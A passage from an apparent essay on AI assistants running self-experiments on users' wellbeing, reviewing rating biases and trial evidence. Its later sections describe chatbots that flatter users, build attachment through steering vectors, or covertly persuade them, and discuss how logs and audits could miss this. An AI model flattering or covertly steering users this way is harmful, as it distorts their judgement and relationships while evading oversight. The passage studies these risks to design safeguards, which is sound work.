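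Under the peak-end rule, things that happen shortly before the question count for more. Suppose she feels like a 6 for all 15 of her waking hours, except during a half-hour walk that ends just before the question at nine, when she feels like an 8. The walk raises her average for the day by 0.07 points. If she followed the rule exactly, the walk would be both the peak and the end, and she would rate the day 8. Real ratings will fall somewhere between her average and 8, so a morning walk that she enjoyed just as much would probably raise her rating less. The assistant could check for this by asking how she feels at random moments in a few of the weeks, or by moving some walks to the morning.

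Asking her to look back at the end of the trial would make matters worse. *Well-being Changes from Year to Year* found that people's ratings of their past lives depend strongly on how satisfied they are now. Blome and Augustin (2016), in *Measuring change in subjective wellbeing*, describe the resulting dilemma for medicine, where response shift can distort ratings taken before and after a treatment, and memory errors can distort ratings made in hindsight.

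Remembered experience still matters, because she may care about having evenings she is glad to look back on, and her memory of the walks will influence whether she keeps taking them. But an assistant should not present her memory of a day as a measurement of how she felt during it.

### Options that get worse before they get better

Even perfectly accurate ratings can lead a short trial to the wrong answer. Suppose the user starts training for a half marathon. In the first week she is sore and tired, and her mood is 0.6 points lower than it would have been without training. The effect is −0.4 in the second week, −0.2 in the third and zero in the fourth. It rises to 0.2 in the fifth week and 0.4 in the sixth, then stays at 0.5 from the seventh week on. Over a year, training raises her mood by an average of 0.43 points.

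A trial that compared four weeks of training with four weeks without would find an average effect of −0.3 points. With the noise assumed earlier, the standard error is 0.40, so about 77% of such trials would estimate a negative effect. Ten times as much data from the same early stage would raise that to 99%. Even eight weeks of training would show an average benefit of only 0.05 points. Switching every week could be worst, because if she lost her fitness in each week off, every training week would be like her first.

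Therapy can also feel worse before it helps, when the early sessions bring up things a person has avoided for years. Anderson and colleagues illustrate the general point with an athlete who is in real discomfort at the gym and proud of it afterwards. The assistant could ignore ratings from the early weeks, but only if it knew beforehand how long the bad stretch would last. Otherwise it could excuse any failing option by saying that the benefits are still to come.

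Medical researchers often face long waits for the outcome they care about, and use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for the late one. A surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. Under the strictest standard, which the statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989, the whole effect of the treatment on the late outcome has to show up in the surrogate. If S is the early measure, Y the late outcome and A the option chosen, then

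P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

In words, once someone knows S, learning which option the person chose tells them nothing more about Y.

First-month mood fails this test for running. Suppose that, other things being equal, users who are one point happier in the first month are half a point happier a year later. Training lowers first-month mood by 0.3 points, so an assistant relying on that pattern would predict a loss of 0.15. But training also makes her fitter, which separately adds 0.65 points, so the true effect after a year is a gain of 0.5. A treatment can also improve the early measure and worsen the later outcome. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients on some of these drugs died more often than patients on placebo.

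An assistant that just has to choose between options needs only a surrogate that ranks them in the same order as the late outcome would. Her pace at a given heart rate might be enough to compare two training plans, but not to tell whether running suits her better than finishing her novel. She can't check a surrogate on her own, because she lives through the year only once. The evidence has to come from many people who tried similar things and reported both early and late results. The model Anderson and colleagues suggest, which uses the first part of a conversation to predict how it will turn out, would need the same check and might fail on kinds of advice that were rare in its training data.

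### Better measurement and what it costs

She can use several measures with different weaknesses. If the nightly ratings, the random prompts and her sleep all improve in the walking weeks, a quirk of memory is a less likely explanation. But more measures also raise the chance of a false alarm. With five unrelated measures, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. So she should name the main measure before the trial and treat the others as checks.

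Anchored scales help detect drift in how a user rates her days. Before starting, she could describe what a 3, a 6 and a 9 look like in her life. Her 6 might be "slept all right, dull meetings, wrote half a page". Once a month, the assistant would show her the descriptions without the numbers and ask her to rate them again. If she now gives the old 6 a 5, her standards have probably risen. But she may remember her original numbers, or her rating may have dropped because she no longer cares about writing half a page.

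Her partner or a close friend could also report how she seems. They don't rate her on her own private scale, and they may notice that she has become short-tempered before she does. But they can't see her mood directly, and they usually know which condition of the experiment she is in that week. They also have to agree to take part, and she has to be comfortable with an assistant asking other people about her.

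Slow effects can only be measured by asking the user later. Anderson and colleagues propose follow-ups that would at first be used only to evaluate assistants, and to train them only after researchers had validated the answers. They accept that the answers can be sparse and biased, and that wanting more of them could encourage surveillance. Collecting little data protects the user's privacy but limits what anyone can learn about her in particular.

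Denton and colleagues are more pessimistic about practicality. Diary studies and panels that follow people for years are hard to run at a large scale, and their results usually arrive too late to affect how developers build a model. An assistant that already talks to its user every day makes a diary much easier to run, though no less tedious to fill in. Daily contact doesn't solve attribution, since one rating a year later can't show whether running is the reason the user is happier.

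The last option is to let the user define the outcome. She might count finished pages, evenings she would like to repeat, or days she put off calling her sister. Page counts don't drift the way a happiness scale does, and choosing her own outcomes fits Denton and colleagues' observation that standards of wellbeing differ between people and cultures. She could still raise her count by writing shorter pages, or find in March that she no longer wants what she chose in January. A nightly rating, one outcome of her own and a follow-up after three months seem a reasonable compromise for a trial of evening walks.

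### If the ratings only put her days in order

If a user's ratings only rank her days correctly, so that a better day never gets a lower number, the gap between a 5 and a 6 may differ from the gap between a 7 and an 8. Comparing average ratings can then be misleading. Suppose she rates four walking days 6, 6, 6 and 6, and four other days 5, 5, 5 and 8. The walking days average 6 and the others 5.75. But if the day she rated 8 was good enough to count as a 10, the other days average 6.25, and the conclusion reverses.

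The ranking of her days doesn't depend on how the numbers are spaced, so the walking day is still better in 12 of the 16 possible pairs of a walking day and a non-walking day. Sometimes the ranking also shows which average is higher. If the best walking day beats the best other day, the second-best walking day beats the second-best other day, and so on down to the worst, walking days have the higher average on every scale that keeps the order. Rank-based statistical tests also give the same result on all such scales.

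If the points on her rating scale are unevenly spaced, the assistant can't tell how large a benefit is. It couldn't say that walks help twice as much as an earlier bedtime, weigh a 0.3-point difference against an unwritten chapter, or combine her ratings with other people's through partial pooling. However, people probably don't use scales that unevenly. In *Measuring the unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found in experiments that people depart only mildly from equal spacing. They then recalculated more than 30,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers, and most estimates kept their direction under mild departures. Comparisons of size and tests of significance were much less reliable. The assistant is therefore safer telling her that walks seem to help than that they add 0.6 points.

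The ratings must rank days consistently across the whole trial, so that a day rated 7 in December is at least as good as a day rated 6 in October. Even consistent ratings wouldn't show whether she should keep training for the half marathon. In the first month, they would correctly rank most training days below the days off, but the assistant would still be wrong to tell her to stop.

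## Have people who ran such trials ended up better off?

A trial with accurate ratings may still not help the user. She might drop out, finish with a result too noisy to use, or get a clear result and ignore it. Even if she acts on it, the habit that did best may be hardly better for her than the one she would have chosen anyway. Researchers have studied all of these possibilities, though mostly in trials that used text messages and simple apps rather than conversational assistants.

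### Thirty days of text messages

StudyOfMe, an American project, let members of the public run trials much like the evening-walk trial. The project, described in *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Influence of mHealth-Supported N-of-1 Trials* (Kravitz, Aguilera and colleagues, 2020), recruited volunteers through social media and a New York radio show. Each volunteer chose to test meditation with deep breathing, gratitude journaling, physical activity or acts of kindness to strangers. Over 30 days, they spent five-day periods either doing the activity or following their usual routine, in random order. Every evening they got a text message with a request to rate that day's stress, focus and happiness from 0 to 10, and instructions for the next day. Within a week of finishing, they got a link to their results.

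The researchers planned for up to 10,000 volunteers, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Massive Individualized N-of-1 Experiments (MINEs)*. In the end, 824 people opened the first questionnaire, 447 enrolled and 259 completed the final survey. Most of the 259 were women, and more than half had an advanced degree. They rated the system about as easy to use as a microwave oven, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why 42% of those who enrolled didn't finish the final survey. Some may have found 30 days of questions tedious, or lost interest in the activity.

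In the final survey, 56% took their results to mean that the activity was somewhat or highly beneficial for them. Kravitz, Aguilera and colleagues also measured enthusiasm on a scale from 1 to 5, combining how helpful people thought the activity was with how likely they were to continue it. They tried to predict enthusiasm from how confident people had been beforehand that the activity would help, how they read their own results, and the results themselves, which were scored by adding up the improvements in stress, focus and happiness.

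| Predictor of enthusiasm | Own reading | Reported results | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence beforehand, per point | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Own reading of the results, per step | 0.54 | – | 0.48 |
| Reported results, per point | – | 0.10 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Variation explained | 33% | 14% | 31% |

According to the middle column, someone whose ratings were a full point better on all three scales during the activity would be only 0.3 points more enthusiastic than someone equally confident whose ratings hadn't changed. Judging the activity one step more beneficial, say "somewhat" instead of "minimally", is associated with an increase in enthusiasm of about half a point.

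The last column is consistent with people having used their data. If everyone read their results perfectly and then decided how they felt about the activity, the results would add nothing to a model that already included the reading. It is more worrying that people's readings predicted their enthusiasm so much better than the results themselves did, which suggests that the readings reflected much besides the results. Prior belief seems to have influenced them. Among people who remembered being very confident beforehand, 68% read their results as at least somewhat positive, compared with 53% of the others. The survey also asked for the reading and the enthusiasm together, so someone who had come to love her gratitude journal may have read its results more favorably for that reason.

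Fifteen days per condition give a noisy answer, and people returned only about 70% of the daily ratings, so it was sensible not to rely on the numbers alone. It's also reasonable that the results mattered most to people who had doubted the activity. But the researchers asked people how confident they had been beforehand only after the trial, when they may have misremembered. The researchers also had no comparison group and didn't track anyone's wellbeing after the trial, so StudyOfMe can't show whether the volunteers ended up better off.

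### Following the schedule

StudyOfMe grew out of Hack Your Health, a tool for 18-day self-experiments. *Does It Work for Me?* (Phatak, 2019) tested the tool with 28 people, who could try meditation, exercise, gratitude journaling or blocking distracting websites. They completed 91% of the surveys but followed the schedule only 72% of the time. When their results and impressions disagreed, they often trusted their impressions. Phatak concluded that the tool may have helped mainly by giving people structure, accountability and a reason to reflect. If so, a user could get much of the benefit from a diary and a reminder, without randomisation.

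An app called Self-E had similar problems. Daskalova, Kyi and colleagues, in *Self-E* (2021), had 16 people use it for two weeks, and the participants followed its daily instructions 73% of the time. Some lapses were deliberate. One woman had chosen to test whether eating less sugar helped her, but she refused when the app told her to eat cookies: "I'm not going to intentionally do something bad for me." Without cookie days, she had nothing to compare the other days with. Most of the participants had never heard of self-experiments, and 15 of the 16 said that if left alone, they would make the change for a few weeks and see whether they felt better than before.

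Self-E handles lapses by comparing days according to what people actually did, regardless of what it had assigned. This keeps more of the data useful but partly undoes the randomisation. Suppose walks have no effect and a user's days average 6.5. The assistant schedules walks on 14 of 28 days, and she skips the walk on the four worst of these, which average 4.5. Her ten walking days then average 7.3 and the other 18 about 6.1, so walks appear to add 1.2 points. Comparing the days by what the assistant had scheduled would correctly show no difference. But when walks do help, that comparison understates the benefit because it counts skipped walks as if they had happened. If she skipped four of 14 walks, a true benefit of 0.3 points would be measured as about 0.2.

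Participants also distrusted results that contradicted their beliefs. One had expected to have less energy for the first couple of days and more after that, and thought the app had calculated its answer too early. The complaint was fair, since Self-E reports a result after as few as three days in each condition. Another participant became suspicious when the stated probability that a habit helped went from 66% to 58% to 97%. Twelve of the 16 participants still found the app useful.

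How well people follow a schedule varies widely. Daskalova and colleagues cite an app called QuantifyMe, whose rigid schedule only one of 13 participants completed, and another called TummyTrials, whose users followed the instructions 95% of the time. TummyTrials helps people with irritable bowel syndrome identify which foods trigger their symptoms, so its users had an urgent reason to want the answer. People who are only mildly curious about something, such as whether evening walks help them, may be less likely to finish a trial.

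### Clear answers and firm preferences

Patients with chronic pain also had a good reason to finish their trials. In PREEMPT, each patient worked with a clinician to choose two treatments to compare, with options ranging from ibuprofen to massage. An app then picked the order, sent reminders and asked about pain and side effects every day. Of the 108 patients assigned to do this, 95 completed their trials.

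Kravitz, Marois and colleagues studied 87 participants who had said which treatment they preferred both before the trial and after seeing the results (*Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials*, 2021). Only 24% got a clear answer if that means one treatment was significantly better for pain. The figure rises to 63% if it means any improvement in pain, together with any improvement in three of five other outcomes such as sleep and fatigue, but this looser standard will count many differences that are due to chance.

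By the strict standard, 21 patients got a clear answer, and this is what they preferred afterwards:

| Preference before the trial | Patients | Preferred the better treatment for pain | Preferred the other | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better treatment for pain | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| The other treatment | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

None of the three patients whose data contradicted their preference changed their minds. Among those who had been unsure, four ended up preferring the better treatment and three the worse one. Of the 66 patients whose trials gave no clear answer, 54 still ended up with a definite preference. In all, 40% of the 87 patients changed their preference in some way, including becoming sure or unsure, but the trial results explain little of this.

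The numbers are tiny, and patients had reasons to disagree with their trial results. Some may have accepted a little more pain in exchange for being less drowsy, and many had years of experience with their treatments. In interviews, PREEMPT patients said they had paid at least as much attention to their own daily ratings as to the computer's analysis. This makes it harder to argue that the trial itself improved the patients' choices, though it may not trouble people who would leave the judgement to the patient.

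### Pain and stress afterwards

*Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials* (Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the main results of PREEMPT, comparing the 108 patients in the trial group with 107 who received their usual care. Six months later, pain was interfering less with daily life in both groups. The improvement was 1.36 points larger in the trial group, on a scale from 41 to 78, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from an advantage of 2.91 points to a disadvantage of 0.19. Patients in the trial group did report sharing more in decisions about their medication. For anyone who values people's control over their own treatment, that is a benefit even if their pain was no better.

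A more recent study comes closer to what an assistant would do. In *Randomized Personalized Trial for Stress Management Compared to Standard of Care*, Goodwin, Chandereng and colleagues (2026) recruited 212 Americans with high stress and gave them all recordings of guided meditation, yoga and brisk walking. Half did N-of-1 trials, with each activity in two blocks of two weeks. The other half used the recordings whenever they liked. Everyone rated their stress from 0 to 10 at three random moments a day. After 12 weeks, people in the trial group got a report on which activity had reduced their stress most, while the others got a report on how their stress had changed. Everyone then picked one activity for a final two weeks.

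Between the beginning and those final weeks, stress fell by 0.50 points in the trial group and 0.31 in the comparison group. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.496). Calculated from the published spreads, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.7 points in favour of the trials to 0.3 against them, so a modest benefit remains possible. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in mood, fatigue, pain, confidence or concentration.

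Of the 81 people who got a recommendation and then chose an activity, 41 chose the recommended one. Walking was popular regardless of the recommendation. About 29 of the 81 would have matched their recommendation by chance, given how often the reports recommended each activity and how often people chose it. The reports may therefore have influenced about 12 people's choices, and some of those people may already have known what suited them.

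So it is unsurprising that the groups ended up so similar. Goodwin and colleagues planned their study to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, or half a point of stress. If a report helps only by changing which activity someone picks, and it changed the choice of 12 people in 81, each of those 12 would have needed to end up with about 3.6 points less stress to produce an average difference that large. Their stress had averaged only about 4 points to begin with.

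Among people who followed the recommendation, stress did fall by 0.66 points more than in the comparison group (p = 0.049), while those who chose something else did no better than the comparison group. Goodwin and colleagues think the trials might have worked if more people had followed the advice, but they hadn't planned this analysis and advise caution. It was the only one of 14 such comparisons to reach significance. People who follow advice may also differ from people who don't. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, those who said they had followed a chatbot's tip about a hobby also reported higher wellbeing.

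Earlier trials are also inconclusive. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) found 12 studies that compared N-of-1 trials with ordinary care, eight of which had published results. Only one found a significant benefit on its main outcome, how acceptable parents found a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. That study hadn't properly randomised the families and had outcome data for fewer than half of them. Most of the 12 were too small to detect a modest benefit. The largest, I-STOP-AFib, enrolled 446 people with an irregular heartbeat and lost nearly 30% of them. It found fewer episodes in the N-of-1 group but no significant gain on its main outcome.

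A company deciding whether to offer trials to its users needs to know whether people who are offered them do better on average. A group comparison can show this even if every user tests something different, though some supporters argue that comparing groups is the wrong way to judge a method designed for individuals. In December 2025, De Carvalho and colleagues still described better patient outcomes as something N-of-1 trials could "potentially" achieve, which seems about right.

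The more encouraging results tend to involve giving something up. *Conduct and Implementation of Personalized Trials in Research and Practice* (Kravitz and Duan, 2022) cites a study in which N-of-1 trials led many patients to stop taking theophylline that wasn't helping them. Someone who stops an ineffective drug saves money and avoids side effects even if she feels no different. Similarly, a user might gain most from finding no sign that her hour-long morning routine helps her, because she could then use the hour for something else. She would need a fairly precise result, though, since a short trial can easily miss a small benefit.

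### Comparing an adviser with generic advice

The people in these studies all tested particular activities or treatments. A person could instead test whether an assistant's personal recommendations help her more than standard ones. *Designing and evaluating an online reinforcement learning agent for physical exercise recommendations* (Meier, Ensari and Konigorski, 2023) presents a design for such a trial for women with endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside the womb.

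After a week of recording her exercise and pain, each patient would spend two weeks getting exercise recommendations based on national guidelines and two weeks getting them from a learning program, in random order. Each day, the program would choose the type, length and intensity of exercise, taking into account her current pain and last three sessions. It would learn from how much her pain fell within two hours of exercising. The program is a contextual bandit that uses Thompson sampling, so it would recommend exercises more often if they seemed to help her.

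Meier and colleagues tested the program on simulated patients, 100 for each of several sets of assumptions. Whenever the choice of exercise made a difference, the program reduced pain more than the fixed recommendations did, even though it had only 14 decisions to make. When the choice made no difference, it did no better. These results show that the program can learn quickly if its assumptions about patients are roughly right. Most of the simulated patients responded according to the same equation that the program used, or a simpler version of it, and their responses to different exercises varied a lot. Real patients' responses may vary much less, which would leave less to learn.

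The design has other weaknesses as a test for one person. The participant switches only once between the two kinds of advice, so a flare-up in the last two weeks could decide the result. Measuring pain two hours after exercise also misses the slower benefits of getting fitter. But the basic idea would suit an assistant. A user could agree to receive its personal suggestions in some weeks and a standard list in others, then compare the two after several switches. If her weeks went equally well with the standard list, she could stop giving the assistant so much information about herself.

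### What a conversational assistant could change

An assistant could make trials cheaper and less tedious. Kravitz and Duan cite an Australian estimate of about AU$23,000 to set up a protocol for a drug trial and roughly AU$600 more for each patient, including recruitment, data collection, analysis and follow-up. For a simple treatment such as walking, software could do much of this work at almost no cost. An assistant could also let the user answer in her own words, move a walk when she has a late meeting, and explain why the trial schedule has her eating cookies on Thursday. Reminders alone probably won't keep people participating, because StudyOfMe, PREEMPT and Self-E all sent them.

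An assistant could also explain results better. Konigorski and colleagues say one advantage of personal trials is that patients can interpret the evidence, but PREEMPT patients were uncomfortable with statistical significance and measures of uncertainty. In one interview study that Kravitz and Duan describe, most patients preferred simple charts, but 23% found charts with margins of error the most helpful for making decisions. A printed report has only one format, while an assistant can start with a sentence and then answer questions. It can also deliver the result the same day, before the user loses interest.

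The same fluency could make a weak result sound convincing. Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026) describes people who give chatbots their calendars, sleep records and heart rates and get back an explanation instead of a bare number. One engineer in India asked Claude which colleague was causing him stress, and it named a "prime suspect". Even if 20 colleagues all affected his heart rate equally, one would have the highest average by chance. He also had no randomised comparison, and he may see that colleague mostly in meetings about late projects.

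Even with careful tools, people can see causes in their data that may not be there. In *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights*, Brown, Moon and colleagues (2026) had seven students label events in their days for four weeks and then see them alongside data from a fitness watch. Stress scores fell by 10 to 14 points after deliberate rest. But people tend to rest when they are stressed, and stress often falls by itself, so the rest may not have caused the drop. One student's stress fell most on Thursday afternoons, which the student suggested was because the week's meetings were over. That is plausible, but a student whose stress fell most on Tuesdays could probably have found a plausible reason too.

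An assistant would probably get more people to act on their results. About three quarters of the people in Luettgau and colleagues' study said they had followed a chatbot's advice, compared with half of those who got Goodwin and colleagues' reports. Whether this helps people depends on how good the results are. If walks truly add 0.3 points, an eight-week trial will still favour staying at home about 23% of the time, and a persuasive assistant would talk the users who got that result out of a good habit. Someone who has walked for ten years and is sure that it helps her may have better evidence than the trial does, in which case she would be better off being as stubborn as the PREEMPT patients were.

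The assistant could also let her judge the result before it comments. It might chart her ratings in the weeks with and without walks, then mix that chart with nine copies in which it has shuffled the labels showing which weeks had walks. If she can't pick out the real chart, she has little reason to believe any explanation of the result, including her own.

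## Do assistants change what users want, and would safeguards stop it?

If a user can't pick out her real chart from the shuffled copies, she can ignore what the assistant says about the real chart. But that test won't help her if months of talking to the assistant have changed what she wants from her evenings. Carroll and colleagues' models and the experiments with simulated users suggest that an assistant could learn to cause such changes. Several recent trials have looked for them in real people.

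### Wanting a friendlier assistant

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal activity to strengthen one trait. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B made the model joke, show emotion and claim to have had experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths of the vector, and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

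| Measure | Friendly versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health after the month | No difference |
| Social health after the month | 0.04 standard deviations higher (not significant) |

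On average, therefore, people wanted the friendly versions without benefiting from them. The estimated effect on emotional health is quite precise, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed their feelings ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. If this label depends only on whether each trend went up or down, chance alone would give it to about a quarter of people, so the 23% is weak evidence of dependency by itself. The randomised comparison is better evidence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a friendly version instead of a cold one.

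Friendly versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones did. On a scale from 0 to 10, that would be 0.25 points, nearly as much as the 0.3 points assumed for evening walks. An assistant that tested its own tone by asking for a rating right after each chat could settle on a friendly one, even though a month of friendly conversations did not improve people's health.

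The researchers chose each person's version and kept it fixed, so their experiment can't show what an assistant would do if it learned from the ratings. But such an assistant might not need to become much friendlier to maximize attachment and appeal. Both peaked when the researchers added the vector at half strength, and they estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already as friendly as Llama with the vector at just over a quarter strength.

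### Choosing whom to talk to

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked whether talking to an AI about feelings makes people want to do it again. In two of their lab experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

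The published counts also show what the same people had chosen before the chat, so the AI may not have drawn them in, although it looks that way.

| Talked to | Chose AI before the chat | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| A human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger and then became more interested in talking to strangers, perhaps because the strangers were less judgmental than they had expected. Talking to an AI for five minutes hardly changed the overall share of people who preferred an AI.

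The study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI is better evidence of a shift towards AI. They randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Among people assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (people could choose both). The changes were similar but smaller among people who could talk about anything, and neither share changed much among those assigned impersonal topics.

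Because the topics were assigned at random, the personal conversations probably caused the shift. However, the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, every group used AI, and nobody recorded whom participants turned to afterwards. The study also doesn't show that the shift was bad for participants, since someone who finds an AI helpful has a good reason to go back to it.

An assistant can also make the alternatives to it seem worse. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) split 1,364 Americans into groups with a sycophantic AI (one that flatters people and agrees with them too readily), a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. Those with the sycophantic or neutral AI discussed personal dilemmas with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with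 their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with other people.

Suppose the user in the evening-walk example compares evening chats with the assistant to phone calls with her sister. If the chats make her less satisfied with the calls, the chats will get higher ratings partly for that reason. Switching back and forth would cancel out a general change in her standards, but not this change, because it lowers her ratings only in the weeks with calls.

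### Hearing that one is in the right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't. Those whose model took their side felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher and said they were more likely to use the model again.

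"Dependence" is a strong word for people saying, after one conversation, that they would return. The other model disapproved of what people had done, so the experiment can't separate the effect of flattery from that of useful criticism. It does show that what makes one person more satisfied can harm someone else. The user might give her evening a 7 because the assistant assured her that the quarrel was her sister's fault, and her nightly rating wouldn't measure the effect on her sister.

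In another of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues labelled replies as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the replies labelled as AI less, but flattery in those replies affected their judgement just as much. Telling users that they are dealing with an AI is respectful, but it may not protect them from the effects of flattery.

### Hidden arguments and open ones

The most reassuring evidence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage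 point, which wasn't statistically significant. One conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against people's views moved support by 21 points, at least when the researchers asked immediately afterwards.

The hidden version rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of its users never heard about it. The few arguments it made were short. Even so, its users were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

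An assistant that runs a trial has an opening to influence the user every night, when it asks about the outcome. In a smaller test that resembles this more closely, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They told some versions of the chatbot to present social media favourably and others to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income (0.034 on the researchers' main scale). Three weeks later, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations.

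None of these chatbots learned from how its user reacted, and the researchers had told the hidden one to hold back. People may also be harder to mislead about their own evenings than about a policy they seldom think about. The experiment therefore gives less reason to worry about an occasional stray remark, but it can't rule out influence from a nightly conversation about the user's day.

### Testing the safeguards

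The evening chat full of praise raises the user's ratings by 0.6 points without improving her days. The most effective way to stop an assistant from recommending it is probably to fix the list of options and the outcome before the trial. But she will probably ask the assistant for ideas when she writes the list, and after a month of personal conversations she may add "talk to the assistant" herself. She could write the list with a friend instead, though that won't reverse changes that have already happened in her preferences.

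A log of every assignment would record which condition the assistant picked for each day and when it made the choice. Anyone could then check that the order was random and that no trial with an unwelcome result was missing. However, the log would not show whether the assistant was warmer on days when it assigned a walk.

Logging every message would close this gap in principle. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion must appear in what a chatbot writes, and suggest that outsiders regularly send chatbots the same prompts and look for changes. This is harder with a personal assistant, whose answers are supposed to differ between users. The persuasion can also be brief. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, and someone reading a single transcript might mistake them for ordinary advice.

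She could also choose outcomes that the assistant can't influence directly, such as how long she sleeps or a friend's report of how she seems. Praise won't lengthen her sleep much, but the assistant could remind her to go to bed early on nights when she tries the option it prefers, and that option would get credit for the extra sleep. Such outcomes can also miss the harm. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, counting the hours people spent with others would have shown nothing wrong.

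If a separate party does the analysis, the assistant can't try several statistical models and report the one it prefers. For a simple comparison of averages, that party could be a short published program. But it would receive the same ratings and find that the chat adds 0.6 points. To detect a problem, it would need the messages or some other measure of how she is doing. A human analyst paid by the assistant's developer may also not want to look for one.

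A stopping rule is a condition, set before a trial starts, for ending it early. Suppose her trial ends if, after one week under each condition, her average rating is at least one point lower with the new habit. If her daily ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this rule would stop about 11% of trials of a habit that has no effect, and only 27% of trials of a habit that lowers her mood by half a point. The chat would almost never trigger the rule, because the chat's ratings are high.

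Stopping can also be unpleasant. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people's sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, and 44% chose to say goodbye to the model. Some of those goodbyes may have been ordinary politeness. It would still be sensible to set an end date at the start and give the user a button that ends the trial at once, without first discussing it with the assistant.

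Konigorski and colleagues suggest engagement as one outcome for style trials. Banning it as an outcome would remove the most obvious reward for keeping a user talking, but satisfaction could take its place. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. The ban also wouldn't affect which version a company releases, and *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that business models strengthen the pull towards AI for emotional support. Measuring engagement without rewarding it could still be useful, because a drop can be a warning. The voters who got hidden arguments became less willing to keep using the chatbot.

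Keeping the data on her device would protect her from leaks and from a company looking through it. Konigorski and colleagues want this partly because patterns of behaviour can identify people even without their names. But it wouldn't protect her from the assistant, which can use her data alone to learn what sways her. It would also interfere with the other safeguards, since an outside auditor can't read messages that never leave her phone. She could run the auditor's software on the phone and let it send back only its findings, but she would then have to trust that software as well.

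### Agreeing not to know

Blinding creates another conflict, because reading the log during the trial would show her which condition she is in. In the trial comparing a warm tone with a plain one, hiding the tone's purpose from her starts to look like manipulation, but if the assistant tells her each morning which tone to expect, she is no longer blinded.

Drug trials deal with this by getting consent in advance. Patients know what both treatments are and agree not to know which one they are taking. She could agree to something similar, but the value of her consent depends on what she knows when she gives it.

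| What she agrees to | What stays hidden | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two exact tones, for four weeks | Only the order | She may watch for them and guess |
| Changes in tone generally | The tones and the order | One may be a tone she would have refused |
| Terms of service that mention research | That there is a trial at all | She may not know that she agreed |

The voters in Velez and colleagues' experiment were only partly informed. They had agreed that they might see persuasive information, without knowing its subject or which side it would take. Two universities' ethics offices judged the study exempt from their usual requirements. This arrangement seems reasonable for eight weeks of mild arguments about basic income. It would be a poor model for an assistant that someone uses for years, because the user would be consenting to influence that nobody has yet described.

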